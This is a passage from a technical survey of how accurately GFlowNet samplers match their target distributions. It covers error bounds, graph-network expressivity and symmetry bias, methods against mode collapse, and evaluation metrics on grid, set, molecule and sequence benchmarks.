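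Without such draws, the program can run the test on a list of known high-reward objects. In one experiment with short RNA sequences, the list held 10,000 of about 268 million possible sequences. The test's result applies only to the proportions among the listed objects. It extends to the whole space if the list holds nearly all the reward and Z_θ matches the list's total. Lei and colleagues expect a modest list to hold most of the reward in typical applications, but confirming this requires estimating the reward missing from the list.

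A sampler can have a large loss and still be accurate. For example, if a network for a tree with 59,049 equally rewarded objects is correct except that one object receives a millionth of its proper flow, the squared logarithm for that object is 191, but the TV is only about 0.00002. Lei and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the loss can grow without limit while the TV stays tiny. They also found that a single trajectory often accounts for much of a training batch's loss, which can make training unstable.

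### Errors that more training cannot remove

Gradient descent stops when the gradient is zero, which can happen while the loss is still positive. A small change to one parameter changes h by different amounts on different trajectories, in a pattern that depends on the network. To a first approximation, training can remove only the part of the error that some combination of these patterns can cancel. Hu and colleagues call the size of the remaining error the parameterization incompleteness. The gradient does not depend on this remaining error, so it can be zero whether that error is large or small.

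The residual is zero in a tabular model, which has a separate parameter for every choice at every state. If coverage is also finite and some regularity conditions hold, any parameter setting with zero gradient gives a perfect sampler. Large problems need a neural network that shares parameters between states, which can make the residual positive.

The common type of graph neural network mentioned earlier, which could not distinguish two edges, shows how this happens. It gives each node a numerical description and repeatedly updates it from the descriptions of the node's neighbours. Nodes whose surroundings match at every round end up with the same description, as all six do in a ring of identical nodes. Suppose the next building step adds one of the ring's nine missing edges. Joining two nodes that are two steps apart creates a triangle, while joining opposite nodes creates two squares. The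 network receives the same pair of descriptions in both cases, so it gives all nine edges the same probability. Six of them create a triangle, so the sampler builds the triangle graph two-thirds of the time, whatever the rewards.

Da Silva and colleagues give a construction in which two such indistinguishable steps lead to graphs with rewards of 4 and 8. The sampler must choose each half the time, although the second should be twice as likely. If these are the only two objects, the TV is 0.167. Z_θ would have to be 8 to balance the first graph and 16 to balance the second. Training settles at their geometric mean, 11.3, where the gradient is zero and L is 0.06. Here ρ is 1, and the bound from average loss gives 0.173. The bound is very close to the true error, but the network is not expressive enough to remove that error.

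The problem is provably general for building processes in which each state has only one parent. If two indistinguishable steps lead to branches with different total rewards, no standard graph neural network can sample correctly. This is because these networks can tell graphs apart no better than the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a procedure from 1968. But if the objects are trees and each step attaches one edge to a growing tree, a large enough standard network can approximate any target distribution.

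The proposed fix, the look-ahead GFlowNet, also gives the policy a description of the graph that each step would produce. In the ring example, the two resulting graphs have different descriptions, so the policy can give them different probabilities. In tests on four problems like the earlier one with target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the look-ahead version learned the target accurately, while the standard network still drew each graph half the time. The extra descriptions take more computation, and they don't help when the network's descriptions of the resulting graphs are also identical.

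### How fast training converges

Hu and colleagues also proved how quickly ordinary stochastic gradient descent approaches the target. After T updates, the expected loss is at most a constant times (ε² + 1/T), and the expected symmetric KL divergence is at most a constant times (ε + 1/√T), where ε bounds the residual. If the residual is zero, reducing the bound on the divergence by a factor of ten therefore takes about a hundred times as many updates.

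These rates require a smooth loss, step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/T, and a coverage ratio that stays below a fixed limit throughout training. They also require that every direction in parameter space that affects h has an effect well above zero. If the training distribution changes as the network learns, the changes must be too small to cancel the progress from each update. Replaying old trajectories or mixing in a fixed amount of exploration can help keep them small.

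Training the backward policy on the same balance loss doesn't change the rates. A backward policy with its own training rule has to make smaller updates over time. The rates stay the same if the updates shrink at least as fast as T^(−1.5), but if they shrink as T^(−1.25), the loss falls only as 1/√T.

Earlier results in Yu's *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) are weaker. The smallest squared gradient so far shrinks as T^(−1/2) for flow matching and T^(−1/3) for detailed balance, but a small gradient does not by itself imply accurate sampling. The proofs also use plain differences or ratios instead of the squared logarithms that most programs minimize, so the rates don't carry over directly to those programs.

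All these results assume a fixed reward. If every reward changes by less than a and Z stays the same, each trajectory's probability under a perfect sampler with a fixed backward policy changes by less than a/Z. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* defines a trained sampler's stability in terms of its sensitivity to reward changes of this kind, but its stability proof assumes that training has fully minimized the loss.

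Errors can accumulate when each sampler serves as the starting point for the next. In *Streaming Bayes GFlowNets*, da Silva, de Souza and Mesquita (2024) update a Bayesian posterior as new data arrive, using the previous sampler in place of the old data. They measure error as the root-mean-square difference between log-probabilities. Their bound on the new sampler's error adds the old sampler's error, the error of the new fit, and the errors in both estimates of log Z. It weights the old sampler's mistakes by the new posterior, so a mistake about a hypothesis that once looked negligible can cause a large error if the new data favour that hypothesis. Their analysis also suggests that the old errors matter little when the new batch of data is large.

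### Learning from a fraction of the space

The case for neural samplers is that they generalize, so they should not need to visit every object. Yu's main result on the amount of training needed does not explain how they could avoid it. To reach a TV of ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of trajectories is of order

|S| × n × log(|S|/δ) / ε²,

where |S| is the number of states, n is the maximum trajectory length, and ε and δ are no longer the residual and the excess flow. For a million states, 20 steps, a TV of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 3 × 10^10 trajectories, leaving out an unknown constant. A program that could afford this many could simply list the million states and calculate the exact flows in one backward pass. The formula is an upper bound, so training may need far fewer trajectories, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

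One of the assumptions that Yu calls mild is demanding. It requires every state to appear in a training trajectory with probability at least c/|S| at every stage, for some fixed constant c. A successful sampler for a sharply peaked target violates this when it trains on its own draws, because it visits low-reward objects far less often than that. Yu also assumes that errors at distant steps are almost uncorrelated, that longer trajectories provide proportionally more information, and that flow errors grow only with the square root of trajectory length.

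Visiting most of the space during training does not guarantee that a sampler learns the right distribution either. In *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, Da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025) trained a network to build sets of a fixed size, where the log-reward of a set is the sum of its elements' values. The training trajectories never included element 1. When each set contains 3 of 32 elements, for example, 90.6% of the possible sets leave out any given element. Their training covered just over 90% of the sets, but the network did not learn the right distribution because the data contained no information about the value of element 1. A network trained with some random exploration did learn it.

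A proven bound on total variation distance multiplies the average squared error by a factor that grows as the training distribution over finished objects becomes less uniform. This factor plays the same role as the coverage ratio.

The same researchers obtained the first informative statistical guarantees for how GFlowNets generalize to new trajectories. They used 30,000 independent trajectories and PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the average error of networks with randomly perturbed weights. The first 60% of the trajectories determined a starting distribution over the weights, and the remaining 12,000 were used for the final test. With 95% confidence, the gap between measured and true error is at most 0.019 if later training does not move the weights from that starting distribution, and at most 0.067 if it moves them by a KL divergence of 100. On four tasks with sets, multisets and sequences,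 the bounds on the error were well below 1.

These guarantees cover a substitute measure that compares proportions within small groups of objects, which is narrower than a bound on the TV over all objects. They also assume independent trajectories from a fixed distribution, whereas ordinary training draws from a policy that keeps changing. If that fixed distribution never reaches a mode, the test trajectories will miss it too. In a more theoretical analysis, da Silva and colleagues found that the guarantees weaken as trajectories get longer and targets more sharply peaked.

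### Conditions that are hard to verify

It is hard to establish that a particular trained network meets the conditions of these theorems. Calculating the coverage ratio requires the correct probability of every trajectory, including those in modes that nobody has found. An estimate from the sampler's own draws fails when coverage is poor. In the two-object example, 100,000 draws would probably suggest perfect coverage. The convergence theorems also depend on constants whose values are unknown for real networks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage, the effect of the parameters on h, and the drift of the training distribution need further checking in practice, especially for neural networks.

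Finding an error is easier than ruling one out. If a chemist already knows a good molecule, a program can take it apart with the backward policy and compute h along the resulting trajectories. Values of h very different from those on the sampler's usual draws would reveal an imbalance. Similar values would show only that the sampler draws this molecule in roughly the right proportion to the others the program has checked.

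## Small problems where the exact answer is known

On a small problem, a program can list every object and measure a sampler's errors directly. It finds each object's target probability by dividing its reward by the sum of all rewards. To find the sampler's probabilities, it starts with probability 1 at the empty object. It then goes through the states in building order and divides each state's probability among its children according to the forward policy. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, did this for 72,296 graphs in about ten seconds on one graphics processor.

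### Four standard tests

Da Silva and colleagues measured the TV during training on four problems that are common in this field:

| Problem | Objects | Number of objects | Log-reward or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergrid | Cells of a 12 × 12 grid | 144 | High reward in a few blocks of cells, almost zero elsewhere |
| Sets | 16 items chosen from 32 | 601 million | Sum of a random value for each item |
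| Sequences | Up to 12 letters from an alphabet of 4 | 22 million | Sum over positions of a letter value times a position weight |
| Phylogenetic trees | Family trees of 7 species | 10,395 | Probability of the species' DNA given the tree |

On the hypergrid, the sampler starts in one corner. Each step either raises one coordinate by one or stops, and the cell where it stops is the finished object. In two dimensions, there are 48,620 routes to the cell nine steps along each axis, so the grid also tests whether a method correctly handles objects that can be reached by many routes.

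The experiments compared trajectory balance, subtrajectory balance, detailed balance and a weighted form of detailed balance that divides the loss on each step by the number of finished objects still reachable after it. In the set problem, about 300 million sets are reachable after the first item, so the first step has almost no weight compared with the last. Weighted detailed balance reduced the total variation distance faster than ordinary detailed balance on sets and trees, and did about as well on sequences and the grid. Reversing the weights slowed learning considerably. Errors near the start can do the most harm, but the early flows cannot be right until the later ones are.

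The TV curves range from roughly 0.05 to 0.1 for sets, 0.2 to 0.3 for trees, and 0.4 to 0.8 for sequences and the grid. Sets have the smallest errors even though they form the largest space and 30,000 training trajectories can reach at most 0.005% of them. The set problem is easy because each item contributes separately to the score, so a network can learn an item's value from any set that contains it. The rewards also vary so little that a uniform draw would have a TV of only about 0.3.

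### Exact posteriors

The tree problem is a small case of Bayesian inference. All trees have the same prior probability, so the normalized reward is the exact posterior. Researchers can run a similar check on causal diagrams with five variables, because a computer can score all 29,281 of them. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) did this in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*. They compared a GFlowNet's probabilities for individual features, such as an arrow from one variable to another, with those of the exact posterior and found close agreement.

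Agreement on the probabilities of single arrows is a weaker result than a low TV. Suppose the posterior gives probability one half to a diagram with two arrows and one half to a diagram with neither. A sampler that includes each arrow independently with probability one half gets both arrow probabilities right. But half of the diagrams it draws have exactly one of the arrows. The posterior gives those diagrams probability zero, so the sampler's TV is 0.5.

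### Too many low-reward objects

Early GFlowNet papers mostly counted the good objects that a sampler found. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, instead compared the average reward of a sampler's draws with the average under the target, on biochemical problems small enough to list. An untrained network spreads its draws widely, so its average starts too low and training has to raise it. With trajectory balance, the results were:

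| Problem | Number of objects | Average reward relative to target |
|---|---|---|
| DNA strings that bind the human protein SIX6 | 65,536 | 98.0% |
| DNA strings that bind the yeast protein PHO4 | 1,048,576 | 78.3% |
| Small molecules scored by an energy gap | 58,765 | 100%, after 8,405 rounds |
| Small molecules scored by binding to an enzyme | 34,012,224 | 100%, after 45,840 rounds |

On SIX6, the network made 800,000 draws during training, about twelve for every possible string, and its average still settled 2% too low. Shen and colleagues also cite a result from the original GFlowNet experiments on molecules. A molecule with ten times the reward was only about 3.8 times as likely to be drawn, so the sampler drew low-reward molecules too often.

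The three remedies tested were replaying high-reward objects more often, scoring each step by the partial object it produces, and directing more flow through parts that high-reward objects share. Together, they cut the number of rounds needed to match the target average on the enzyme problem from 45,840 to 5,570, and they closed the gap on SIX6. On PHO4, however, the combination reached only 73%, worse than plain trajectory balance.

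These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In a later experiment on PHO4, da Silva and colleagues reached 97.0% with trajectory balance, although the set-ups may not be comparable. Average reward is also a weak test of calibration, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. On the list with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, a sampler that always returned the third object would have the right average reward, 3, but a TV of 0.7.

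Da Silva and colleagues found a real example of this problem. They trained two GFlowNet variants without requiring the flow into a finished object to equal its reward. Such a sampler draws x in proportion to R(x) times an arbitrary learned factor, so it need not match the target. Both variants scored 100% on a version of the average-reward test that caps scores at 100%. Ordinary trajectory balance scored 93.7% on sets and 81.4% on multisets, but it was much closer to the target as measured by a surrogate for TV. The lead developer of one variant told them that the published code for the set problem had left out the requirement.

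### Objects left out of training

A sampler for a large space must assign sensible probabilities to objects that were not in its training data. Atanackovic and Bengio tested this on all graphs with up to seven nodes, each in one of two colours. They used three reward functions of increasing difficulty, which depend on the number of nodes of each colour, the colours of neighbouring nodes, and groups of four mutually connected nodes. To make the test demanding, they picked graphs with at least six nodes and withheld each one from training, along with everything that can be built from it, until 10% of all graphs were withheld.

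The networks ranked the hidden graphs well. With trajectory balance, the rank correlation between learned probability and reward was 0.88 on the hardest task and 0.95 to 0.96 on the others. A network trained only to predict rewards scored 0.92 and 0.98. The networks ranked the best graphs less reliably. In the colour-counting task, seven hidden graphs tied for the highest reward, so their average rank, counting from zero, should have been 3. The reward predictor achieved this, but trajectory balance gave them an average rank of 63. On the hardest task, trajectory balance ranked the best hidden graphs slightly better than the reward predictor did.

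Atanackovic and Bengio point out that a sampler can rank the hidden graphs well and still give them the wrong total probability. If these graphs should have 10% of the probability and the sampler gave them 1%, the ranking could be perfect, but the total variation distance (TV) would be at least 0.09.

They also trained networks to copy the exact flows and building probabilities for 90% of the graphs. These networks generalized well to the hidden 10%, and sometimes had smaller errors than a GFlowNet that could visit every graph. This suggests that networks can represent the right policy, and that part of the difficulty comes from learning it through trial and error. The comparison favours the copying networks somewhat, because computing the exact flows requires the rewards of the hidden graphs.

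Atanackovic and Bengio also found that off-policy training can make the ideal solution much harder to reach, although it does not change that solution. On the two harder tasks, networks trained on a fixed distribution of finished graphs sometimes never approached the right frequencies, even when no graphs were hidden. Mixing in even a small share of steps from a policy that aims for all graphs equally could increase the error. The same networks still estimated individual rewards reasonably well. No such failure appeared on grids or bit strings, so the problem depends on the task.

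### Symmetric graphs

Treating equivalent building steps as different is another source of error in graph problems. In the earlier ring of six identical nodes, six of the nine missing edges give the triangle graph and three give the two-squares graph. If these are the only finished objects and their rewards are equal, each graph should appear half the time. The correct policy therefore gives each triangle-making edge a probability of 1/12 and each square-making edge 1/6.

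A simple program applies the balance condition to each edge separately. With both rewards equal to 1, the condition is Z × (probability of the edge) = 1, so every edge gets a probability of 1/9. The triangle graph then appears two-thirds of the time instead of half, and the total variation distance (TV) is 0.167. The loss is already zero, so more training does not help, and neither does a more expressive network, such as one that can tell the two kinds of edge apart.

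The size of the bias depends on a graph's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling its nodes that leave the graph unchanged. A(x) is the number of symmetries of x. The ring has 12, the triangle graph 2 and the two-squares graph 4. For a step from s to s′, the number of equivalent ways to take the step, divided by the number of equivalent ways to undo it, is A(s)/A(s′). In the example, this ratio is 12/2 = 6 for the triangle graph and 12/4 = 3 for the two-squares graph. When the ratios along a trajectory are multiplied, the terms for the intermediate graphs cancel, which leaves A(start)/A(x). The simple program therefore draws x in proportion to R(x)/A(x).

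*Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) corrects this by multiplying the reward by the number of symmetries. In the example, the rewards become 2 and 4. The nine edges then have a total weight of 6 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 24, and the triangle graph correctly gets half of it, 12. This method counts symmetries only once for each finished graph, whereas the direct solution checks for equivalent steps at every stage of building.

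The bias can be large. Graphs with seven identical nodes have between 1 and 5,040 symmetries. Without a correction, a sampler would draw the complete graph, in which every pair of nodes is joined, 5,040 times less often than an equally rewarded graph with no symmetry. The effect is usually smaller for molecules, but a molecule made of a central atom and four identical neighbours has 24 symmetries. Atanackovic and Bengio also stress that a sampler must account for equivalent steps to learn the right distribution.

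### Why training keeps missing the same modes

A correct reward and an expressive network help little if training never reaches some modes. *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on a 31 × 31 grid. The sampler starts in the centre and takes exactly 30 steps, each time moving to a neighbouring cell or staying in place. A random walk ends back at the centre about once in 75 tries. It has less than a one in a trillion chance of ending in a given corner, because every step must go in one of the two directions that lead there.

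Let A be the set of trajectories to modes that are easy to reach, B all the others, and Q the distribution that training draws from. The average loss is then

Q(A) × (average loss on A) + Q(B) × (average loss on B).

Training reduces the loss on A first, because most of its trajectories end there. The remaining average loss is the loss on B multiplied by Q(B). As in the earlier two-object example, a large loss on B barely changes the average, because training almost never draws trajectories that end there. As the sampler gets better at reaching A, Q(B) shrinks further, which weakens the only signal that could correct the problem. In terms of the proofs, the coverage ratio grows while the measured loss falls.

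Larger batches do little to break this loop. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of GFlowNets*, note that the extra trajectories come from the same policy, so most of them return to known modes. The expected number of tries needed to reach a missing mode grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the route to it. Drawing finished objects uniformly would solve this on a small grid, but in many real problems valid objects are hard to generate uniformly.

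### Training on what is left over

The boosting method trains several networks in sequence. After the first network has trained, the program freezes it and estimates how much reward it accounts for. For an object x, this estimate is the average of Z × P_F(τ)/P_B(τ | x) over trajectories τ that the backward policy draws from x. The next network trains on the remaining reward.

Suppose the first network has found only the last two objects on the four-object list and draws them in the right proportions. It accounts for rewards of 0, 0, 3 and 4, so its Z is 7. The remaining rewards are 1, 2, 0 and 0, so the second network learns a Z of 3. To draw a sample, the program picks the first network with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. This gives exactly the target probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

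The method has two versions. In the residual version, the new network has to match the reward left after subtracting the old network's estimate. This fails when the old network overestimates an object's reward, because the remainder is negative, so the program limits how much it subtracts. In the additive version, the sum of the old and new estimates has to match the full reward.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested the additive version on three targets, with the same total number of training rounds for one, two or three networks. The errors they report are consistent with averages over the 961 cells of the grid. On that reading, the TVs without random exploration are approximately:

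| Target | One network | Best boosted result |
|---|---|---|
| Two rings | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Two crescents | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Eight separate peaks | 0.86 | 0.62 |

Boosting worked well on the rings and crescents. On the eight peaks, it left most of the error in place, and ordinary exploration without boosting did at least as well. A single network that took 30% of its steps at random had a TV of about 0.48, and three boosted networks with the same exploration did no better. On the rings, random steps barely helped a single network.

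The team also used the method to design antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. With 30% random steps, two networks trained with the residual version found about 60,000 distinct peptides with high predicted activity, while a single network found about 5,000. The additive version found only 163. Results varied widely between runs.

The main drawback is that each new network needs estimates from all the earlier ones. With N earlier networks and K backward trajectories for each, training requires K × N extra trajectories for every finished object. Sequences written from left to right need less computation because each has only one trajectory. The networks also have to be trained one after another, so adding computers cannot shorten training much.

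### A second network that avoids known regions

Many of the same researchers proposed another approach in February 2026. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, train a main sampler and an explorer at the same time. An object counts as covered if the main sampler's estimate of its reward is at least a fraction α of the true reward. The explorer's task is to draw uncovered objects in proportion to a power of their reward and never to draw covered ones. Its loss for a trajectory τ that ends at x is

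( log [ Z_E P_E(τ) / ( R(x)^β P_B(τ | x) ) + c(x) ] )²,

where P_E is the explorer's forward policy, P_B is now its backward policy, Z_E is its estimate of the uncovered reward, and c(x) is 1 for covered objects and 0 for the rest. This loss is called divergent trajectory balance. For an uncovered object, it is the usual trajectory balance loss with a flattened reward. For a covered object, the logarithm is zero only if the explorer's probability is zero.

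The main sampler trains on its own trajectories and on the explorer's. Its own trajectories have a weight of Z/(Z + Z_E), so the explorer has more influence while the main sampler still misses much of the reward. If α is at most 1, no missed reward remains once the main sampler is correct, so Z_E falls to zero and the main sampler trains only on its own trajectories.

In the experiments, α was 0.2 or 0.3. At α = 0.2, an object with a quarter of its proper flow counts as covered, so the explorer helps find modes, but ordinary training still has to get the exact proportions right. The program also estimates coverage from a single backward trajectory, and this estimate can be inaccurate.

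Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that if both networks have collapsed onto the same set of objects, the average gradient pushes the explorer towards objects outside that set. The push is proportional to the gradient of the explorer's probability of leaving the set. With the usual softmax policy, that gradient shrinks along with the probability, so the push is close to zero after a near-total collapse, and the explorer therefore still takes some random steps.

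The method reached a lower TV than random exploration and two other learned explorers on the rings, the eight peaks and a standard hypergrid. It also found roughly ten times as many promising peptides as competing methods. These comparisons are by number of trajectories. The method uses half the batch size to compensate for having two samplers, but it still has to store and update a second network.

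### Dividing the space among many networks

The mixture method, published in October 2026, trains up to 64 networks in parallel. A classifier divides each object's reward among them. If the classifier gives one network 75% of an object with reward 4 and another network the remaining 25%, they train on rewards of 3 and 1. To draw a sample, the program picks a network in proportion to its Z and runs it. The shares of each object add up to one, so the mixture is correct if every network matches its own part of the target.

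The classifier learns to predict which network produced an object. If a network starts to sample one region more often than the others, the classifier gives it a larger share of the reward there, which leads it to specialize further. In an extended version, each network also sends up to 128 of its 1,024 trajectories per round to the networks that the classifier rates as more suitable. Balance losses need no correction for this exchange.

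Younis and colleagues tested the method on ten-dimensional hypergrids with up to 10^12 cells. These grids have too many cells to list, but formulas or simple rules identify the modes, so a program can count how many the networks find. The networks shared a fixed budget of 262 million trajectories, so each one trained for less time as the number of networks grew.

With trajectory balance, the mixture methods generally found as many modes or more as networks were added. Independent networks and copies of one network that averaged their updates found fewer, by up to a factor of ten on two of the six reward functions. On a reward with 1,023 isolated peaks, adding networks did not help any method. Only an evolutionary method with eight or fewer networks found every peak.

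The advantage also depends on the loss. With subtrajectory balance, splitting the budget hardly hurt independent networks, and on one reward function all the methods finished within 7% of each other at 64 networks. With detailed balance, exchange often made results worse. On one grid, with up to 16 networks, it found 17 to 51 modes, while the other methods found 95 to 229.

A round with 64 networks took 713 milliseconds when the networks were independent, 976 for the basic mixture, 1,249 for copies with averaged updates, and 1,477 for the mixture with exchange. Younis and colleagues blame much of the time added by exchange on their implementation, which makes every network wait for the slowest one.

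They also tested the method on a plant-breeding problem with 1,024 optimal combinations of genes. With 64 networks, the exchange version found 39% of the optima, independent networks 31%, and copies with averaged updates 20%. The basic mixture did no better than independent networks. However, the problem has 20 gene positions with two options each, so there are only 1,048,576 combinations. The budget was 250 times that number, so listing every combination would have found all the optima with 0.4% of the budget. Some optima have lower rewards than others, so even a perfect sampler would visit them less often.

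The only direct check of calibration tested a mixture of four networks on a grid with 1,024 modes. The mixture's KL divergence from the target was 0.00015, compared with about 0.01 for the individual networks. This is good evidence that the four networks combine as intended. But the modes hold only 0.7% of the target's probability, so a sampler that missed half of them and doubled the probability of the rest would have a divergence of just 0.005. The check also treats everything outside the modes as a single total, so it doesn't reveal errors in how the other 99.3% is distributed.

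| | Boosting | Explorer | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of training | One network after another | Two networks together | All networks in parallel |
| Source of new modes | Reward that earlier networks miss | Draws outside covered regions | A learned division of the reward |
| Networks needed to draw samples | All | Main sampler only | All |
| Main extra cost | Estimates from every earlier network | A second network to train | Many networks, a classifier and communication |

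### Why success may not carry over to larger problems

Random exploration becomes much less likely to reach distant modes as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose a hypergrid has ten cells along each axis and modes one cell in from the corners. A policy that chooses uniformly between raising a coordinate and stopping reaches the farthest mode about once in 10,000 tries in two dimensions, but only about once in 360 billion in ten dimensions. A method that relies on a small share of random steps can therefore pass the two-dimensional test and still have almost no chance of finding the same kind of mode in ten dimensions.

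Small tests also allow far more training relative to the size of the space. The SIX6 network made twelve draws for each object in the space, and the plant-breeding networks had 250 trajectories for each. With 10^60 possible molecules, a sampler has to generalize from a tiny fraction of them. The set problem shows that this can work when the reward is a simple sum. Real rewards lie somewhere between a simple sum and a reward with no learnable structure, and we can't determine where by testing on an artificial reward.

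Failures on small problems are more likely to carry over to larger ones. A network that cannot distinguish two steps in a small graph will also fail to distinguish similar steps in larger graphs. Uncorrected symmetry bias can also grow with size. The factor of 5,040 for the complete graph with seven nodes rises to about 3.6 million with ten.

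## Large design problems where the target cannot be listed

Drug-like molecules and long biological sequences are too numerous to list, so researchers cannot compute a sampler's total variation distance (TV) from its target. They usually judge the sampler by the objects it produces. The common measures are easy to compute, but a sampler can score well on any of them while drawing objects in the wrong proportions.

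| Measure | How researchers compute it | A wrong sampler that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Modes found | Count the distinct objects above a reward threshold, often after grouping similar ones | One that visits each mode once and never returns |
| Top-k reward | Average the rewards of the k best distinct objects | One that draws only the best objects |
| Diversity | Average the similarity between pairs of the best objects (lower is more diverse) | One that draws the right kinds of objects at the wrong frequencies |
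| Relative mean reward | Divide the average reward of the draws by the average under the target, and cap the result at 100% | One that draws high-reward objects too often |
| Correlation | Compare log-probabilities with log-rewards on a test set | One that draws in proportion to the square of the reward |

Mode counts and top-k rewards are often computed from every object found during training, so they can be high even if the final network no longer draws most of those objects.

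For *GFlowState*, Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) interviewed GFlowNet developers at Mila, the Quebec institute where the method originated. The correlation between sampling probability and reward is a typical summary measure there. Developers estimate the probability of each test object by taking it apart along several random backward trajectories. The test set should cover the full range of rewards, since developers cannot tell from good objects alone whether the sampler draws bad ones too often.

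A sampler's log-probabilities can correlate perfectly with the log-rewards even when the sampler doesn't match the target. On the list with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, a sampler that draws in proportion to the squared reward has frequencies of 0.03, 0.13, 0.30 and 0.53. Its correlation is 1, but its TV from the target is 0.13.

### The original molecule experiment

The paper by Bengio and colleagues that introduced GFlowNets included a molecule-design problem that researchers still use to test later methods. The aim is to find molecules that bind to soluble epoxide hydrolase, a protein involved in respiratory and heart disease. The sampler builds each molecule using up to eight fragments from a library of 72. At each step it either stops or picks a fragment and a place to attach it. The problem has up to 10^16 states.

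Simulating how a molecule fits into the protein is slow. The team therefore ran docking software on 300,000 molecules and trained a separate network to predict the results. Most scores fall between 0 and 10. The reward was proportional to the tenth power of the predicted score, which concentrates probability on good molecules. The comparison included MARS, an MCMC method for molecules, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After a million molecules each, the results were:

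| Method | Mean score of best 10 | Mean score of best 1,000 | Mean similarity among best 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 8.45 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| MARS | 8.31 | 7.64 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 8.25 | 7.82 | 0.62 |

Similarity here means Tanimoto similarity, roughly the share of structural features that two molecules have in common. Building molecules at random gives a similarity of 0.23 but very poor scores, so diversity is informative only among molecules that score well. PPO was also a weak baseline for diversity because its bonus for randomness was close to zero.

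In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 distinct molecules with predicted scores above 8, compared with only 233 among the 300,000 docked molecules. The number of modes depends heavily on how a mode is defined. If all molecules with the same core of rings and connecting chains count as one mode, the GFlowNet found more than 1,500 modes with scores above 8, and MARS found fewer than 100. Bengio and colleagues also counted modes another way, treating a molecule as a new mode only if its similarity to every earlier one was below 0.7. By that definition, the GFlowNet found just over 500, even with the score threshold lowered to 7.

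A further test came closer to laboratory practice. The program started with 2,000 docked molecules, proposed 200 more in each round, docked them and retrained its score predictor on the results. After 1,800 new docking runs, the ten best molecules had an average score of 8.83 with the GFlowNet and 8.27 with MARS. The GFlowNet's molecules were also more varied.

The sampler searched well, but it drew low-reward molecules too often. A molecule with a score of 8 should be about 18 times as likely as one with a score of 6, but by the network's own estimates it was only about 5 times as likely. Those estimates covered only the last 5,000 molecules drawn, so they could not reveal modes that the sampler never reached.

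### Newer methods that find more modes

Researchers have reported much larger gains with recent methods. In *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, Malek, Laajil and colleagues (2026) train a second network to draw objects on which the main network has a large loss. The second network's reward is R + λL, where L is the main network's loss and λ is a weight. The main network then trains on a mixture of trajectories from both networks. On a difficult sequence problem, this method found more than 40 times as many valid modes and cut the team's measure of exploration error by about 99%.

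In this case there is some evidence that better search also produced better sampling. The team ran the same method on two-dimensional grids, where the exact answer is available. If the reported errors are averages over the cells, ordinary training had a TV of about 0.75 on every grid from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128, which is what a sampler would get if it found only one of four equal modes. The new method reduced the TV to between 0.03 and 0.07. An earlier method that rewards novelty did about as well on the grids.

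Researchers have also applied GFlowNets to messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making a protein. Many RNA sequences encode the same protein, and a designer wants one with several good properties at once. *Curriculum-Augmented GFlowNets For mRNA Sequence Generation* (2025) describes a network trained on proteins of varying length, treating longer proteins as harder. Its best sequences were about as diverse and covered about as wide a range of trade-offs as those from a network trained only on long proteins, and it reached this performance four times faster.

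A gain in modes can also come from a change to the target itself. Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, add a parameter α to the balance condition. For a trajectory of n steps, the condition becomes

αⁿ × Z × P_F(τ) = (1 − α)ⁿ × R(x) × P_B(τ | x).

At α = ½ this is ordinary trajectory balance. At any other value, a sampler with zero loss draws an object built in n steps in proportion to R(x) × ((1 − α)/α)ⁿ. With α = 0.8, each extra step makes an object four times less likely relative to its reward. If all objects take the same number of steps, the extra factor cancels, and α affects only training.

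Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a sampler trained with a fixed α other than ½ may not match the reward distribution, so they start with a different value and gradually move it towards ½. Across problems with sets, bit strings and molecules, they found up to ten times as many modes. The gain varied widely with the training loss. On one set problem, the number of modes rose from 24.8 to 55.8 with detailed balance but only from 23.2 to 24.8 with trajectory balance.

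### Comparing proportions within small batches

Da Silva and colleagues proposed a measure that tests proportions directly, Flow Consistency in Subgraphs (FCS). It works as follows:

1. Choose a small batch S of objects.
2. Compute the sampler's probability of drawing each object, and divide by the total for the batch.
3. Divide each object's reward by the batch's total reward.
4. Compute the TV between the two sets of proportions.
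5. Repeat with other batches and take the average.

In symbols, FCS is the average over batches of

½ × Σ | p(x)/p(S) − R(x)/R(S) |,

where the sum runs over the objects in S, and p(S) and R(S) are the batch totals. The normalizing constant Z does not appear, because only the batch's own total reward matters. If a batch contains the objects with rewards 1 and 4, their correct shares are 0.2 and 0.8. A sampler that draws them equally often has an error of 0.3 on that batch.

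For text-like objects with one trajectory each, p(x) is the probability of that trajectory. For others, p(x) is again estimated from backward trajectories. Da Silva and colleagues proved that FCS is zero exactly when TV is zero, as long as every batch of the chosen size can be selected. With a batch of two, FCS compares the ratio of two probabilities, and with a batch that includes every object, it equals TV.

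On problems small enough to check, the rank correlation between FCS and TV was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and FCS was up to a thousand times faster to compute. But the samplers compared were already fairly accurate, with TVs of roughly 0.02 to 0.04 for sets and 0.1 to 0.2 for sequences. The comparison therefore does not show how well FCS tracks TV for a sampler that has missed most of its target, and it included no molecules.

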